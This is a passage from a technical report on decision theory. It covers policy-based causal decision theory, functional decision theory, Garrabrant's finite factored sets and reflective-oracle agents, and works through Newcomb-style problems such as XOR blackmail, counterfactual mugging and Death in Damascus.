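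Leaving the probability of heads at one half is the hardest step to justify, because the agent knows how the coin landed. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, defends this step for a version of CDT that intervenes on policies. Barnett's rule is that the agent should not condition on anything that happens after her policy is in place and before she acts. Barnett admits having no compelling argument for this rule in the mugging case, and appeals instead to Derek Parfit's story of a traveller stranded in a desert. A driver who can tell whether she is lying will rescue her only if she will reward him once she is home. A traveller who conditions on being home won't reward the driver, so he leaves her behind.

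This supports ignoring some observations, but by the time the traveller pays, she has already benefited from being someone who pays, whereas the mugged agent would have benefited only if the coin had landed the other way.

A swindler might also keep tossing the coin until it landed heads and only then ask for money. Barnett answers that this is a different decision problem, in which refusing is the answer to the policy query. The agent therefore has to know how the person asking chose when to ask, because it could see the same heads and request from an honest predictor.

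### When the agent sees the prediction

In some problems, the agent observes a prediction before she acts. In transparent Newcomb, she can see into both boxes, and in one version the predictor puts the million in the second box if and only if he predicts that she will take only that box. Suppose her policy is to take only the second box if and only if it is empty. If he fills it, she takes both boxes, and if he leaves it empty, she takes only that one. He is wrong either way, so no predictor can be 99% accurate about her, and the problem as stated is inconsistent.

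The inconsistency appears in the graph as a cycle. The act depends on the prediction, because the agent sees it, and the prediction depends on the act. Her policy also contradicts the purely statistical claim that 99% of one-boxers find a full box and 99% of two-boxers an empty one, so the inconsistency doesn't come from backward causation.

MacDermott and colleagues propose that an accurate prediction should depend on the agent's policy and not on her act. The graph then has no cycle, and the modeller can combine any table for the prediction given the policy with any table for the act given the prediction. The philosopher Christopher Meacham had avoided the problem by banning the troublesome policies. Under MacDermott and colleagues' condition they are allowed, but the predictor has to answer a more precise question, such as what she would do if she saw a full box. If he is right about this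 99% of the time, all four policies have a definite value:

| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| one-box | two-box | $990,010 |
| one-box | one-box | $990,000 |
| two-box | two-box | $11,000 |
| two-box | one-box | $10,010 |

The policy in the last row is the one that caused the inconsistency. It is now merely a bad policy. (Evaluating transparent boxes by their worst case raises other difficulties, which infra-Bayesian models address.)

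XOR blackmail meets the condition only because the story makes the letter depend on whether the agent would pay if she received it. If the letter depended instead on whether she actually pays, a payer with termites would have no consistent outcome. If the letter comes, she pays, so it should not have come. If it doesn't come, she has termites and hasn't paid, so it should have come. Death in Damascus would fail in the same way if Death announced which city he was going to and the agent's policy was to go to the other one.

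### Intervening on a mathematical fact

A deterministic program's output for a given input is a mathematical fact. If the program defects, supposing that it cooperates is like supposing that 6,288 + 1,048 is not 7,336. Schwarz argues that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, and also that this supposition would break the rules of probability. The agent presumably remains certain of the axioms of arithmetic while she supposes something that contradicts them, so she gives probability 1 to the axioms but not to everything that follows from them.

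He also asks whether the program, if it had given a different answer in this problem, would have given a different answer in other problems too. If so, FDT might recommend an act because a different act has advantages in some other problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares want an operator that takes any mathematical sentence and determines how probable everything else would be if the sentence were true. They don't know how to define one, so they assume that someone has drawn a graph of the logical dependencies and apply the ordinary do operator to it. They also argue that an agent only needs to answer narrow questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would differ if the agent's algorithm had a different output.

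This reply answers part of Barnett's objection that FDT could recommend any act, because any outcome follows from a false supposition. An intervention sets one node and recalculates the downstream nodes from their tables, rather than deducing their values from the supposition, so a false value at one node doesn't imply that every box is both full and empty. The objection succeeds only if the modeller fills in the tables or draws the arrows by deduction from the false supposition.

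The modeller still has to work out what the arrows and tables should be, which MacDermott and colleagues call FDT's epistemic problem. For updateless CDT, a researcher could randomly assign policies to similar agents, just as she could randomly assign acts for ordinary CDT. But no known experiment could show, even in principle, what would happen if a mathematical function had a different output.

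Schwarz suggests that the agent could suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which might have been true. Yudkowsky and Soares reject a similar variant, in which the agent imagines using a different decision function. They argue that Newcomb's predictor examined the function she actually uses, so she would also have to imagine that he treated it as if it behaved like the replacement, which brings back the mathematical falsehood. Their argument works if she imagines changing her function after the prediction. But if she imagines having been a different kind of agent all along, the predictor would have examined that agent and predicted her choice correctly.

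### Policy nodes without logical causation

Barnett's policy-based CDT takes this second route. The graph contains only physical causes, and the agent chooses the act a with the highest value of

Σₒ P(o | do(Π = πₐ)) · u(o)

where πₐ means being the kind of agent who does a in this problem. The policy node represents the earliest physical system that faithfully implements her decision procedure. For a program, this is the original source code, even if someone wrote it on a napkin. In a deterministic universe, the initial state of the universe would also fix what she does, but it doesn't implement her decision procedure.

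Under this definition, whether the twins should cooperate depends on how they came to run the same algorithm. Suppose a professor writes an algorithm on a whiteboard and two students each build a machine that follows it. What the professor writes is the policy node, and it affects both machines, so each should cooperate. Now suppose the professor asks each student to build an agent using their favourite decision theory, and they independently write the same algorithm. Each machine's policy node is now its own student's design, which doesn't affect the other student's. Defecting is then better by 1, so both machines defect and each gets −9.

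Under FDT, the machines cooperate in both cases because they carry out the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to calculators on opposite sides of the universe, which agree even if humans and aliens discovered arithmetic separately. FDT does better for the twins here, but linking decisions this way can have odd results. Schwarz imagines someone who knows that having a child would make him miserable, and who believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born, so FDT recommends that he have a child. In a physical graph, his policy doesn't affect his father's unless both came from one source.

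The date of the policy node can matter as much as the copies it affects. In a problem from Soares and Fallenstein, a researcher has an agent's original code and can release a virus that costs each of them $150 unless the agent pays him $100. He will release it only if he is confident she will pay. After he gets the code but before he decides, she can rewrite herself so that she never pays. Soares and Fallenstein argue that even an agent who chooses policies by their physical effects would not rewrite herself, because the researcher is studying the old code. Barnett replies that the old code is the policy node, so if her policy is to rewrite herself, the researcher can already see this in the code and won't release the virus.

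The modeller must also choose which policies to compare. In another of Barnett's examples, a gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550, but anyone who preregistered last year gets $100 off. The agent can't remember whether she preregistered, and assigns probability p to having done so. Joining is worth 100p − 50 dollars, so she should join only if p is at least one half. But if the policy node includes "preregister and join" as an option, that policy is worth $50, so she joins whatever p is. Barnett therefore lets policies differ only in the act she is now choosing because, given her uncertainty, her policy doesn't determine whether she preregistered.

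Meacham's version of policy choice ignores more evidence. The agent picks a strategy for every decision problem at once, using the probabilities she should have had before she had any evidence. Barnett objects that Meacham doesn't explain why those probabilities should guide her now. The two proposals can disagree about counterfactual mugging if the coin landed before anyone wrote the agent's program. Under Barnett's rule, she ignores only what happened after her policy was in place, so she can take heads into account and refuse. Under Meacham's, she still gives heads a probability of one half, so she pays.

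## Finite factored sets: finding what comes before what without drawing arrows

A mechanised causal graph can include the agent's policy, but the modeller still has to decide which way the arrows run. For the twins, two graphs with different arrows gave the same probabilities but led to opposite recommendations. Garrabrant's *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021) proposes a representation without arrows. Pearl's methods can sometimes infer the direction of an arrow from probabilities, but only after someone has divided the world into variables. Garrabrant starts with a set of possible worlds, considers every variable definable on it, and uses the independence between variables to infer which come before which.

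### Partitions, factors and histories

A partition splits a set of worlds into parts that don't overlap and together cover the set. Every variable corresponds to a partition, with one part for each value the variable can take. *Finite Factored Sets*, a talk transcript from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares a partition to a question about a hidden world, where each part is a possible answer.

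A factorisation is a set of partitions, called factors, such that choosing one part from each factor always leaves exactly one world. Each factor has at least two parts. For the set {0, 1, 2, 3}, "small or large" and "even or odd" form a factorisation, because each combination, such as small and odd, describes exactly one number. Either of these also forms a factorisation with "inner or outer", which separates 1 and 2 from 0 and 3. The only other factorisation has a single factor with four parts.

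The number of worlds is the product of the number of parts in each factor, so a set with a prime number of worlds has only one factorisation, which has a single factor. A set of six worlds has 61 factorisations, and a set of eight has 1,681.

A finite factored set is a finite set of worlds together with a factorisation of it. The factors are independent sources of chance that settle everything else. Three definitions follow:

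- The history of a variable X, written h(X), is the smallest set of factors whose values are enough to settle X.
- X and Y are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common. Otherwise they are entangled.
- X is before Y if h(X) is contained in h(Y), and strictly before Y if h(Y) also contains a factor that h(X) lacks.

If the factors are "small or large" and "even or odd", the history of "inner or outer" contains both, so each factor is strictly before it. The MIRI transcript compares a history to a past light cone, the region of spacetime from which an event could have been influenced. The past light cone of an earlier event lies inside that of a later one. But in a factored set, "before" refers only to histories and need not match the order on a clock.

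Learning something can entangle variables that were orthogonal. Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024), in *Factored space models*, a later reworking of the theory, use two coin tosses as an example. The tosses are separate factors, but once someone learns that they matched, each reveals the other. The history of X given an event E is therefore the smallest set of factors C that meets two conditions:

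1. Within E, the values of the factors in C settle X.
2. Learning E creates no connection between the factors in C and the rest. In other words, combining the C-values of one world in E with the remaining values of another always gives a world in E.

Given that the coins match, the history of the first toss contains both factors, because the first factor alone fails the second condition. X and Y are orthogonal given Z if, for every value of Z, their histories given that value share no factor.

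### The theorem about independence

Garrabrant's main theorem connects these definitions with probability. A probability distribution on a factored set gives each factor its own probabilities and multiplies them to get the probability of a world. X and Y are orthogonal given Z if and only if, in every such distribution and for all values x, y and z,

P(x, z) · P(y, z) = P(x, y, z) · P(z)

This is the usual definition of conditional independence, in a form that also works when z has probability zero. The proof represents each event as a polynomial whose variables stand for the parts of the factors. Independence in every distribution then becomes an identity between polynomials, which holds only when the polynomials split into pieces that involve separate factors.

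The theorem requires independence in every distribution because independence in one can be a coincidence. If two coins are fair, the first toss is independent of whether the tosses match, even though matching depends on both tosses. A slight bias in the second coin removes this independence. (Garrabrant and colleagues mistakenly put the bias in the first coin, which leaves the independence intact.) They also prove that two variables are orthogonal if their independence survives all sufficiently small changes to the factors' probabilities, so one need not check every distribution.

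To represent a decision problem this way, a modeller can follow five steps.

1. List the possible worlds, leaving out any combination that the problem rules out.
2. Write the act or policy, the prediction, any observation and the payoff as partitions.
3. Choose a factorisation whose factors are independent, treating an independence as orthogonality only if it doesn't look like a coincidence.
4. Find each variable's history, which shows what is orthogonal to what and what comes before what.
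5. If the agent has observed something, find the histories again given the observation.

Among the six problems, Garrabrant discusses only counterfactual mugging, so this report constructs the other models from the definitions.

### Newcomb's problem with a 1% error

Suppose that an agent takes one box with probability 70%, and that the predictor errs 1% of the time whichever she chooses. There are four worlds:

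| Act | Prediction | Error | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| one-box | one-box | no | 69.3% |
| one-box | two-box | yes | 0.7% |
| two-box | one-box | yes | 0.3% |
| two-box | two-box | no | 29.7% |

The error is independent of the act by assumption, but it is not independent of the prediction. The predictor is wrong 0.43% of the time when he expects one-boxing (0.3 out of 69.6) and 2.3% of the time when he expects two-boxing (0.7 out of 30.4). The act and the error can therefore serve as the two factors. The history of the prediction contains both, so the act is strictly before the prediction.

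Garrabrant proves that a more complicated model with hidden factors can't reverse this order, using an example with two bits in which the first is orthogonal to whether they match. The argument for Newcomb's problem is as follows.

1. The prediction and the error together settle the act. Every factor in the act's history is therefore in the history of the prediction or of the error.
2. The act and the error are orthogonal, so every factor in the act's history must be in the prediction's.
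3. The prediction and the act together settle the error. By the same reasoning, every factor in the error's history is in the prediction's.
4. The error doesn't have the same value in every world, so its history contains at least one factor. That factor is in the prediction's history but not in the act's.

The predictor still fills the box before the agent reaches for it. But if the agent always acts on her predisposition, the predisposition and the act divide the worlds in the same way, so they are one variable. The prediction depends on everything that determines this variable and on the error. Spohn's reduced graph has an arrow from the act to the prediction for a similar reason.

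A causal decision theorist can object that the act and the predisposition are different things that happen to agree. Garrabrant and colleagues show how to turn any causal network into a factored set, with one factor for each variable and each combination of its parents' values. The network with a predisposition then has 32 worlds and five two-valued factors: one for the predisposition, one for how she would act under each of the two predispositions, and one for what the predictor would expect under each. The act and the prediction both depend on the predisposition, but neither comes before the other.

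This larger model can produce the same four probabilities, but only with special numbers. For example, it does so if 70% of agents are predisposed to one-box, the act always follows the predisposition, and the predictor misreads each predisposition 1% of the time. Other combinations also work, but almost any small change to the factors' probabilities makes the act no longer independent of the error. Inferring that the act comes first therefore means treating this independence as structural and rejecting the larger model. Someone who thinks the agent could have acted against her predisposition will not accept that.

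The order of the prediction and the act also depends on where the error occurs. Everitt and colleagues put the error in the act, which matches the contents of the box 99% of the time. If 70% of boxes are full, the error is then independent of the prediction but not of the act, so the prediction comes first. Suppose instead that 70% of agents are predisposed to one-box, agents act against their predisposition 1% of the time, and the predictor misreads it 1% of the time. The predictor is then wrong about 1.4% of one-boxers and 3.3% of two-boxers. Predictions of one-boxing and two-boxing are also wrong 1.4% and 3.3% of the time, respectively, so neither the act nor the prediction is independent of the error, and this argument gives no order.

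### An even chance, and a perfect predictor

At exactly 50% the inference fails. The predictor is then wrong 1% of the time whichever act he predicts, so the prediction is also independent of the error. If both independences were orthogonality, the act would be strictly before the prediction and the prediction strictly before the act. At least one must be a coincidence, but we can't tell which from the probabilities, because they fit either the act and the error or the prediction and the error as factors.

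With a perfect predictor, only two worlds remain: the agent one-boxes and the predictor predicts it, or the agent two-boxes and the predictor predicts that. Because two is prime, this set of worlds has a single factor. The act and the prediction are the same partition, so neither is strictly before the other.

No world in this set has her taking both boxes and finding the million, so the argument that two-boxing always adds $1,000 relies on worlds the model leaves out. The modeller could keep all four worlds and give the error a probability of zero. But if the factors are still the act and the error, changing the act while holding the error fixed also changes the prediction. The two-boxing argument requires a factorisation in which the act can vary while the prediction stays the same, as in the 32-world model.

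### The twins and Death in Damascus

With two exact copies of a deterministic program, there are also two worlds, one in which both cooperate and one in which both defect, so their acts are the same variable. The payoffs of 1 and −10 never occur, which leaves only 0 and −9 to compare.

Now suppose each copy's hardware occasionally slips. The factors are the program's choice and the two slips. Each act's history contains the program's choice and its own copy's slip. The acts are entangled, but neither is before the other. They become orthogonal given the program's choice.

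This symmetry disappears if the twin matches the agent 99% of the time whichever act she chooses. If she cooperates with probability 70%, the calculation is the same as in noisy Newcomb, and her act comes before her twin's. The match rate does depend on which act the twin chooses. This setup fits an original and a slightly faulty copy better than two equal copies. For equal copies that sometimes disagree, the match rate can be the same for both acts only if each act has probability one half.

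With a perfect predictor, Death in Damascus again has two worlds, one where the agent stays and dies and one where she spends $1 to flee and dies anyway. In neither does she survive and get the $1,000, so the calculation that makes a CDT agent keep switching between the cities can't begin.

If Death is right only 99% of the time, all four combinations are possible, and the agent's act is before Death's destination unless she is equally likely to stay or flee. A CDT agent who deliberates in small steps ends up staying with probability 0.50051, which is close to that exception. Death's error rate is then 0.998% when he goes to Damascus and 1.002% when he goes to Aleppo. Detecting this difference reliably would take roughly a hundred million encounters.

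### The letter, the coin and what it means to observe

In XOR blackmail, the termites and the agent's policy are the factors. They are orthogonal, and the letter's history contains both.

Once the letter arrives, only two worlds remain possible, one where the agent's policy is to pay and there are no termites, and one where its policy is to refuse and there are termites. Combining the policy from one world with the termite state from the other gives a world in which no letter came, so the history of each variable given the letter contains both factors. The termites and the policy are therefore entangled given the letter, just as the coins became entangled when someone learned that they matched.

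The act of paying differs from the policy of paying. She pays in only one of the four worlds, the one where she is a payer and has no termites. The history of the act therefore contains both factors, so the termites come before it.

This is the same factored set as noisy Newcomb with different names. The policy replaces the act, the termites replace the error, and the letter replaces the prediction. If 70% of agents would pay, even the four probabilities are the same. The problems differ in their payoffs and in what the agent knows when she chooses, since she sees the letter here but doesn't see the prediction in noisy Newcomb.

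In counterfactual mugging, the factors are the coin and the policy. Learning that the coin landed heads leaves two possible worlds, one in which she would pay and one in which she would refuse. Unlike learning of the letter, this doesn't make the factors dependent on each other.

Garrabrant uses orthogonality to define when an agent can be said to observe an event. Let A be a partition of the worlds by the agent's options, and W a partition that distinguishes everything she cares about. She observes the event E if

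1. A is orthogonal to whether E happens, and
2. given that E doesn't happen, A is orthogonal to W.

She can then safely choose as if E were true. For example, suppose someone is deciding whether to carry an umbrella if it rains. Her choice doesn't affect the rain, and if it stays dry, what she would have done in the rain makes no difference. If she also has to decide what to do in dry weather, she can divide her policy into two parts and apply the same test to each.

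By this definition, the mugged agent doesn't observe the coin. The first condition holds, but the second fails because her policy affects her payoff on tails. In transparent Newcomb, the first condition fails because the contents of the box depend on her choice. The blackmail letter fails both conditions because her policy affects whether the letter comes and is also entangled with her losses when no letter comes.

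This identifies the assumption behind updating in each problem, but it doesn't show that the mugged agent should pay. A causal decision theorist can say that someone who sees heads has observed it in the ordinary sense, and that the money she could have received on tails is no longer relevant. Garrabrant also suggests that an agent might use orthogonality as a simplifying assumption, such as supposing that her choice has no effect in worlds where a coin landed differently. In the mugging, that assumption lowers her expected winnings, calculated before the toss, by $4,950.

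### Five-and-ten with one possible world

Suppose an agent in the five-and-ten problem knows its program and everything that follows from it. If the program takes the $5, only one world is possible. The factorisation of a one-world set contains no factors, because a factor needs at least two parts. Every variable then has an empty history and is orthogonal to every variable, including itself. The set contains no world in which the agent takes the $10, so the model can't represent what would happen if it did.

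The modeller can add a second world in which the program takes the $10, although that contradicts what the program does, but the payoff in this world could be $10 or nothing. Either way, the set has two worlds and one factor, and the act and the payoff are the same partition. The structure therefore doesn't distinguish the correct belief from the one the spurious proof supports. If the $10 world has probability zero, probabilities don't help either.

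### Structure without a decision rule

| Problem | Possible worlds | Factors | Entangled with the agent's act or policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, 99% accuracy | 4 | act, error | prediction, payoff |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma, exact copies | 2 | shared act | twin's act, payoff |
| Death in Damascus | 2 | act | Death's destination, payoff |
| XOR blackmail | 4 | termites, policy | letter, payment, payoff |
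| Counterfactual mugging | 4 | coin, policy | payoff |
| Five-and-ten, fully known program | 1 | none | nothing |

A factored set gives the structure of a decision problem but no rule for ranking acts, even after the modeller has attached dollar amounts to the worlds in the table. In XOR blackmail, for example, conditioning on the policy alone favours refusing, but conditioning on the letter as well favours paying, although both calculations use the same worlds and factors.

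The modeller could add a rule that changes the agent's factor, leaves the probabilities of the other factors alone and ignores what the agent has observed. This rule gives the benchmark recommendation in the first five problems, and in five-and-ten if the modeller adds a second world with the correct payoff. But it is the policy query from the mechanised graphs in another notation. It works because the modeller has chosen a factorisation in which the act or policy is a factor. A causal decision theorist would choose a different factorisation for Newcomb's problem.

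### Counterfactuals and missing detail

Garrabrant proposes a way to represent "what if" questions. Since any combination of factor values gives exactly one world, one can take the actual world, replace the values of some factors and keep the rest. Setting a factor to a new value always gives a definite result, but setting a variable that isn't a factor may not, because several different changes to the factors could produce the chosen value.

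In noisy Newcomb, suppose the agent one-boxed and the predictor expected it. If the predictor had expected two-boxing instead, either the agent would have two-boxed or the predictor would have made an error, but the change in prediction alone doesn't determine which. Garrabrant calls a variable counterfactable if its value reveals the value of every factor in its history. The agent's act is counterfactable here, but the prediction isn't, because its value doesn't reveal whether the predictor made an error.

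A weaker condition ignores irrelevant detail. A variable is counterfactable relative to W if, given its value, the rest of its history is orthogonal to W. There may then be several ways to change the variable, but which one is used makes no difference to anything the agent cares about.

The act of paying the blackmailer fails even this weaker condition. An agent who doesn't pay could be a refuser without termites, a payer with termites who gets no letter, or a refuser with termites. The first case costs nothing and each of the others costs $1,000,000. By contrast, "What if I were a refuser?" has a definite answer because only the policy changes.

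In 2022 Garrabrant extended this idea from variables to single events and used it to compare EDT and CDT. If an event isn't counterfactable, the agent should first replace it with a more specific event that is. The replacement must be no later than the original, so that the agent adds only details from the original event's history and doesn't have to describe the whole world.

On this account, EDT and CDT add the missing detail differently. EDT picks a more specific event at random, according to its probability given the original, so in the blackmail problem it averages over the three ways of not paying. CDT needs a causal graph, and picks the event in which the act has the chosen value whatever its parents' values are. In the 32-world Newcomb model, that event is either one-boxing under both predispositions or two-boxing under both. The choice doesn't change the prediction, so CDT favours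 two-boxing. The two theories agree if every option is already counterfactable and the agent hasn't observed anything.

Garrabrant thinks both methods add the wrong detail, and that the right detail depends on how the agent reaches her decision. In a prisoner's dilemma against someone with a similar mind, the players may share only part of their reasoning. Suppose the shared part determines both players' acts with probability s, and the twin otherwise chooses independently. With the payoffs used here, cooperating is better by 10s − 1, so she should cooperate if s is above 10%. But the proposal doesn't include a way to measure s.

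Histories also become very large outside toy examples. Almost everything that happened on Earth beforehand may have influenced a real decision, so a counterfactable version of that decision might have to describe an enormous amount. One can shrink the histories by conditioning on events before the decision, such as everything up to the moment the twins entered their rooms, or by using a less detailed description of the world. Either choice adds an assumption about what the agent can ignore.

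### Loops and the order of mathematical facts

An agent's model of the future can seem to create a loop. The podcast interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (AXRP, 2021) illustrates this with chess. A player's guess about her opponent's next move affects her own move, which then affects the opponent's. Garrabrant suggests separating the player's model of the effects from the effects themselves. If the model is a less detailed version of what later happens, it can come before the decision, which comes before the effects.

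Death in Damascus with a perfect predictor has only two worlds, so this separation isn't possible without adding more. A two-world set has only two partitions, one that separates the worlds and one that doesn't. A forecast of the agent's act is therefore either the same variable as the act or a constant that carries no information about it.

Factored sets might also help with FDT's problem of working out which mathematical facts depend on which. Causal graphs are poorly suited to this because they can't fully represent cases where one variable determines another. Suppose that several programs have the same output, and that a predictor sees the output but misreads it 1% of the time. The prediction is independent of the program given the output and, because the program determines the output, also independent of the output given the program. Garrabrant and colleagues prove, for a similar example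 with a list of numbers and its average, that no causal graph can represent exactly these independences. Any graph that included both would also wrongly make the prediction independent of the program and the output together. A factored set with the program and the error as factors represents the independences correctly. Garrabrant and colleagues speculate that combining detailed and summary variables in this way could help with systems that refer to themselves, but they don't model a decision problem.

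For mathematical facts, the probabilities would have to come from a reasoner who hasn't yet worked out the answers. Garrabrant had hoped to infer the order of these facts from logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences, but identifies an obstacle. Suppose a reasoner considers two unrelated yes-or-no questions and thinks all four pairs of answers are equally likely. A third question is whether the two answers agree. Any two of the three questions are independent, yet their answers settle the third. No factored set can make all three pairs orthogonal, and the probabilities give no reason to choose one pair as the factors. Garrabrant expects such cases to be common in logical induction, at least approximately, and has no solution for them.

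## Reflective oracles with causal agents

The models of Newcomb's problem so far give the predictor's accuracy as a number in a table, without representing how the prediction is made. If the predictor and the agent are both programs that can read each other's code, the predictor has to compute what the agent will do, and the agent may try to compute what the predictor will do. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) gives such programs access to a shared device that lets them make these predictions without contradiction.

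### Why programs can't just run each other

One program can predict another by running it, but if each predicts the other this way, neither finishes, because each needs the other's output first. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, find the same regress in *The Princess Bride*, where Vizzini tries to work out which of two cups Westley has poisoned by reasoning about what Westley will expect him to think.

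More computing power doesn't solve the problem. In the game of Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that predict each other perfectly. If the first chooses heads, the second foresees this and chooses tails, but then the first should have foreseen that and chosen tails too. Every pair of choices fails in this way, so at least one player must be unable to predict the other. A halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any ordinary program ever stops, would let a player predict an ordinary program, but not an opponent that also uses the halting oracle.

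A single program can cause the same problem. If programs could always predict what any program will return, one could predict its own output and then return something else.

Game theorists avoid the contradiction in Matching Pennies by letting the players randomise, so that each chooses heads half the time. But they list the players separately from the rest of the world. Fallenstein and colleagues want a player to be an ordinary part of the program that describes the world, just as a rock or a cloud would be.

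### Two conditions on the oracle's answers

The programs here can toss coins with any rational bias and can call an oracle O. A call O(M, p) takes a program M and a rational number p between 0 and 1, and it returns 1 or 0. Roughly, it answers the question "Is the probability that M returns 1 greater than p?" M may itself call O. The oracle is reflective if it meets two conditions for every M that halts with probability 1 and returns 0 or 1:

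- If P(M returns 1) > p, then O(M, p) returns 1 with certainty.
- If P(M returns 1) < p, then O(M, p) returns 0 with certainty.

If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may return either answer and may choose between them at random.

This exception resolves the liar paradox. The liar program asks the oracle about itself and does the opposite:

```
M():   return 1 − O(M, 1/2)
```

Let x be the probability that O(M, 1/2) returns 1. The program then returns 1 with probability 1 − x. If x were below 1/2, the program would return 1 with probability above 1/2, and the first condition would require x to be 1. If x were above 1/2, the second condition would require x to be 0. So x must be 1/2, where the program returns 1 with probability 1/2 and the oracle may randomise.

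The oracle is unreliable about the liar only at a threshold of one half. Asked whether the liar returns 1 with probability greater than 0.49, it always returns 1, and for 0.51 it always returns 0. A program can therefore estimate the liar's probability arbitrarily closely by trying different thresholds, but it can't establish that the probability is exactly one half, which it would have to do to create a paradox.

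Fallenstein and colleagues also assume that separate calls are independent, even on the same question. One call to O(M, 1/2) may return 1 and the next 0, as with two tosses of the same coin. One probability for each question therefore describes the whole oracle.

### Existence and computability

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a reflective oracle exists. They also prove the stronger result that, however one fixes the oracle's answers to some questions in advance, there are still answers to all the others that meet the conditions.

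The proof assigns each question a probability that O(M, p) returns 1, and each program a probability that M returns 1. Any assignment permits certain revisions. A question's probability must become 1 if the program's probability is above p and 0 if it is below p, and it can become any value from 0 to 1 if the program's probability equals p. A program's probability must become whatever its first step implies. For example, if M begins by tossing a fair coin, its probability becomes the average of the probabilities for the two programs it could turn into. An assignment that is one of its own permitted revisions is a reflective oracle.

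An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such an assignment exists. This depends on allowing the oracle to randomise. For the liar, the required answer jumps from 1 to 0 as x passes one half, and if intermediate values were not allowed at that point, no assignment would be a fixed point.

One can find the oracle's answers to a finite set of questions by solving a game. Each question has a main player, whose probability of choosing 1 is the oracle's probability of returning 1. If this player chooses 0, its payoff is p; if it chooses 1, its payoff is the probability that M returns 1. Since M may call the oracle several times, the game also needs copy players to supply independent samples of each answer, and auxiliary players whose payoffs ensure that each copy chooses 1 with the same probability as the main player. For n questions about programs that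 make at most B calls each, the game has n(2B + 1) players, which is three for the liar.

The general proof doesn't show how to compute the oracle. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes an algorithm whose provisional answers converge to those of a reflective oracle, although one can't tell how close they are at any given time. At stage k, the algorithm takes the first k questions, rounds the answers to multiples of 1/2ᵏ, runs each program for at most k steps and rejects any set of answers that already violates the conditions.

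It follows that a reflective oracle can't serve as a halting oracle. If it could, a program could use it to compute the oracle's answer about that same program, instead of querying for the answer, and return the opposite. The program would be deterministic, so randomising the oracle's answer wouldn't avoid the contradiction. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes reflective oracles as a perhaps underappreciated approach to agents inside their environments, mainly because this algorithm exists. AIXI, the standard idealised agent that learns about an unknown computable world, may be harder to approximate.

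### Asking which act is better

Fallenstein and colleagues use the oracle to build an agent that follows CDT. The version for two acts, labelled 0 and 1, has five steps.

1. Write the world as a program W() that calls the agent's program A() wherever the agent acts or someone simulates it. If the agent is uncertain about the world, W() begins by drawing one of the possible worlds at random.
2. Write a second program, W_A(a), in which the agent's act is a, whatever A() would have returned. Everything else stays the same, and running W_A on the agent's actual act must give back the original world: W() = W_A(A()).
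3. Rescale the payoffs so that every utility u lies between 0 and 1.
4. Write a program E() that returns 1 with probability [u(W_A(1)) − u(W_A(0)) + 1] / 2, and 0 otherwise.
5. Let the agent be A() = O(E, 1/2).

The agent queries the oracle once, including the code of E in the query, and performs the act the oracle returns. E runs the world program, which calls the agent, but this doesn't create an endless loop because the agent doesn't run the world program and its single query always finishes.

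The agent chooses the better act. If act 1 has the higher expected utility, the average of u(W_A(1)) − u(W_A(0)) is positive, so E returns 1 with a probability above one half. By the first condition, the oracle then returns 1, and the agent performs act 1. If act 0 is better, the probability is below one half, so by the second condition the oracle returns 0 and the agent performs act 0. If the acts are equally good, the oracle may randomise, which does not affect the agent's expected utility. Conversely, if the agent always performs a best act, the oracle meets both conditions for this question.

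With three or more acts, the agent compares the first two, then compares the winner with the third, and so on.

### Several agents in one world

The world program may contain other agents of the same kind. Each agent has its own E, which replaces that agent's act but still calls the other agents' programs to get theirs. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the agents play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing only her own probabilities, if and only if the oracle is reflective on their questions. This follows from the result for one agent, because each agent chooses a best act against whatever the others do.

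Their stronger existence result shows that every Nash equilibrium arises under some reflective oracle. To prove this, they fix the oracle's answers to the agents' questions at the equilibrium probabilities and then complete the rest of the oracle. Matching Pennies has only one equilibrium, so both players choose heads half the time under any reflective oracle. If two drivers need only choose the same side of the road, both may choose the left, both may choose the right, or each may choose at random, depending on the oracle. The drivers agree on what to expect because they share an oracle, but the definition of a reflective oracle doesn't determine which one they share.

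Some equilibria are unattractive. Suppose two players each get $1 if both choose A and nothing otherwise. Both choosing B is an equilibrium, since neither gains by switching alone. The online notes *mirix stanford report*, from a workshop in May 2015, suggest excluding such equilibria by adding a little noise to the oracle calls and keeping only oracles that are limits of reflective oracles for the noisy programs. This works here because choosing A is better if there is any chance that the other player chooses A by accident.

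Independent oracle calls protect players who randomise. If two calls with the same question always gave the same answer, an opponent in Matching Pennies could repeat the first player's question, learn her choice and win every time. With independent calls, he learns only that she is equally likely to choose either side. The workshop participants also considered an oracle whose answers are correlated. With such an oracle, an agent that follows the same procedure accounts for correlations among the other players' actions but ignores any correlation between their actions and its own.

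The equilibrium theorem assumes that the agents know the world program. If they have to learn how the others behave, each must start by giving some positive probability to the strategy the others actually follow, which game theorists call a grain of truth. This is hard because the best reply to a set of strategies usually lies outside the set. Leike and colleagues illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma that two players repeat indefinitely. Their first set contains strategies that cooperate until a certain round or until the opponent defects, and defect from then on. The best reply is always in this set, so two such players either cooperate forever or, after some round, defect forever. Adding tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, means that the best reply is no longer always in the set.

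Wyeth and colleagues show that the set of strategies computable with a reflective oracle includes every ordinary computable strategy and the best replies to reasonable beliefs about that set. Players with such beliefs come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium if they repeat a game whose rules they know. They can cooperate for causal reasons, because defecting now affects what the opponent does later. The twins meet only once, so they have no such reason to cooperate.

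### Newcomb's problem and the twins as programs

Fallenstein and colleagues don't model the six problems. Applying their procedure gives these results, with the benchmark for comparison:

| Problem | Causal agent's act | Average payoff | Better policy earns |
|---|---|---|---|
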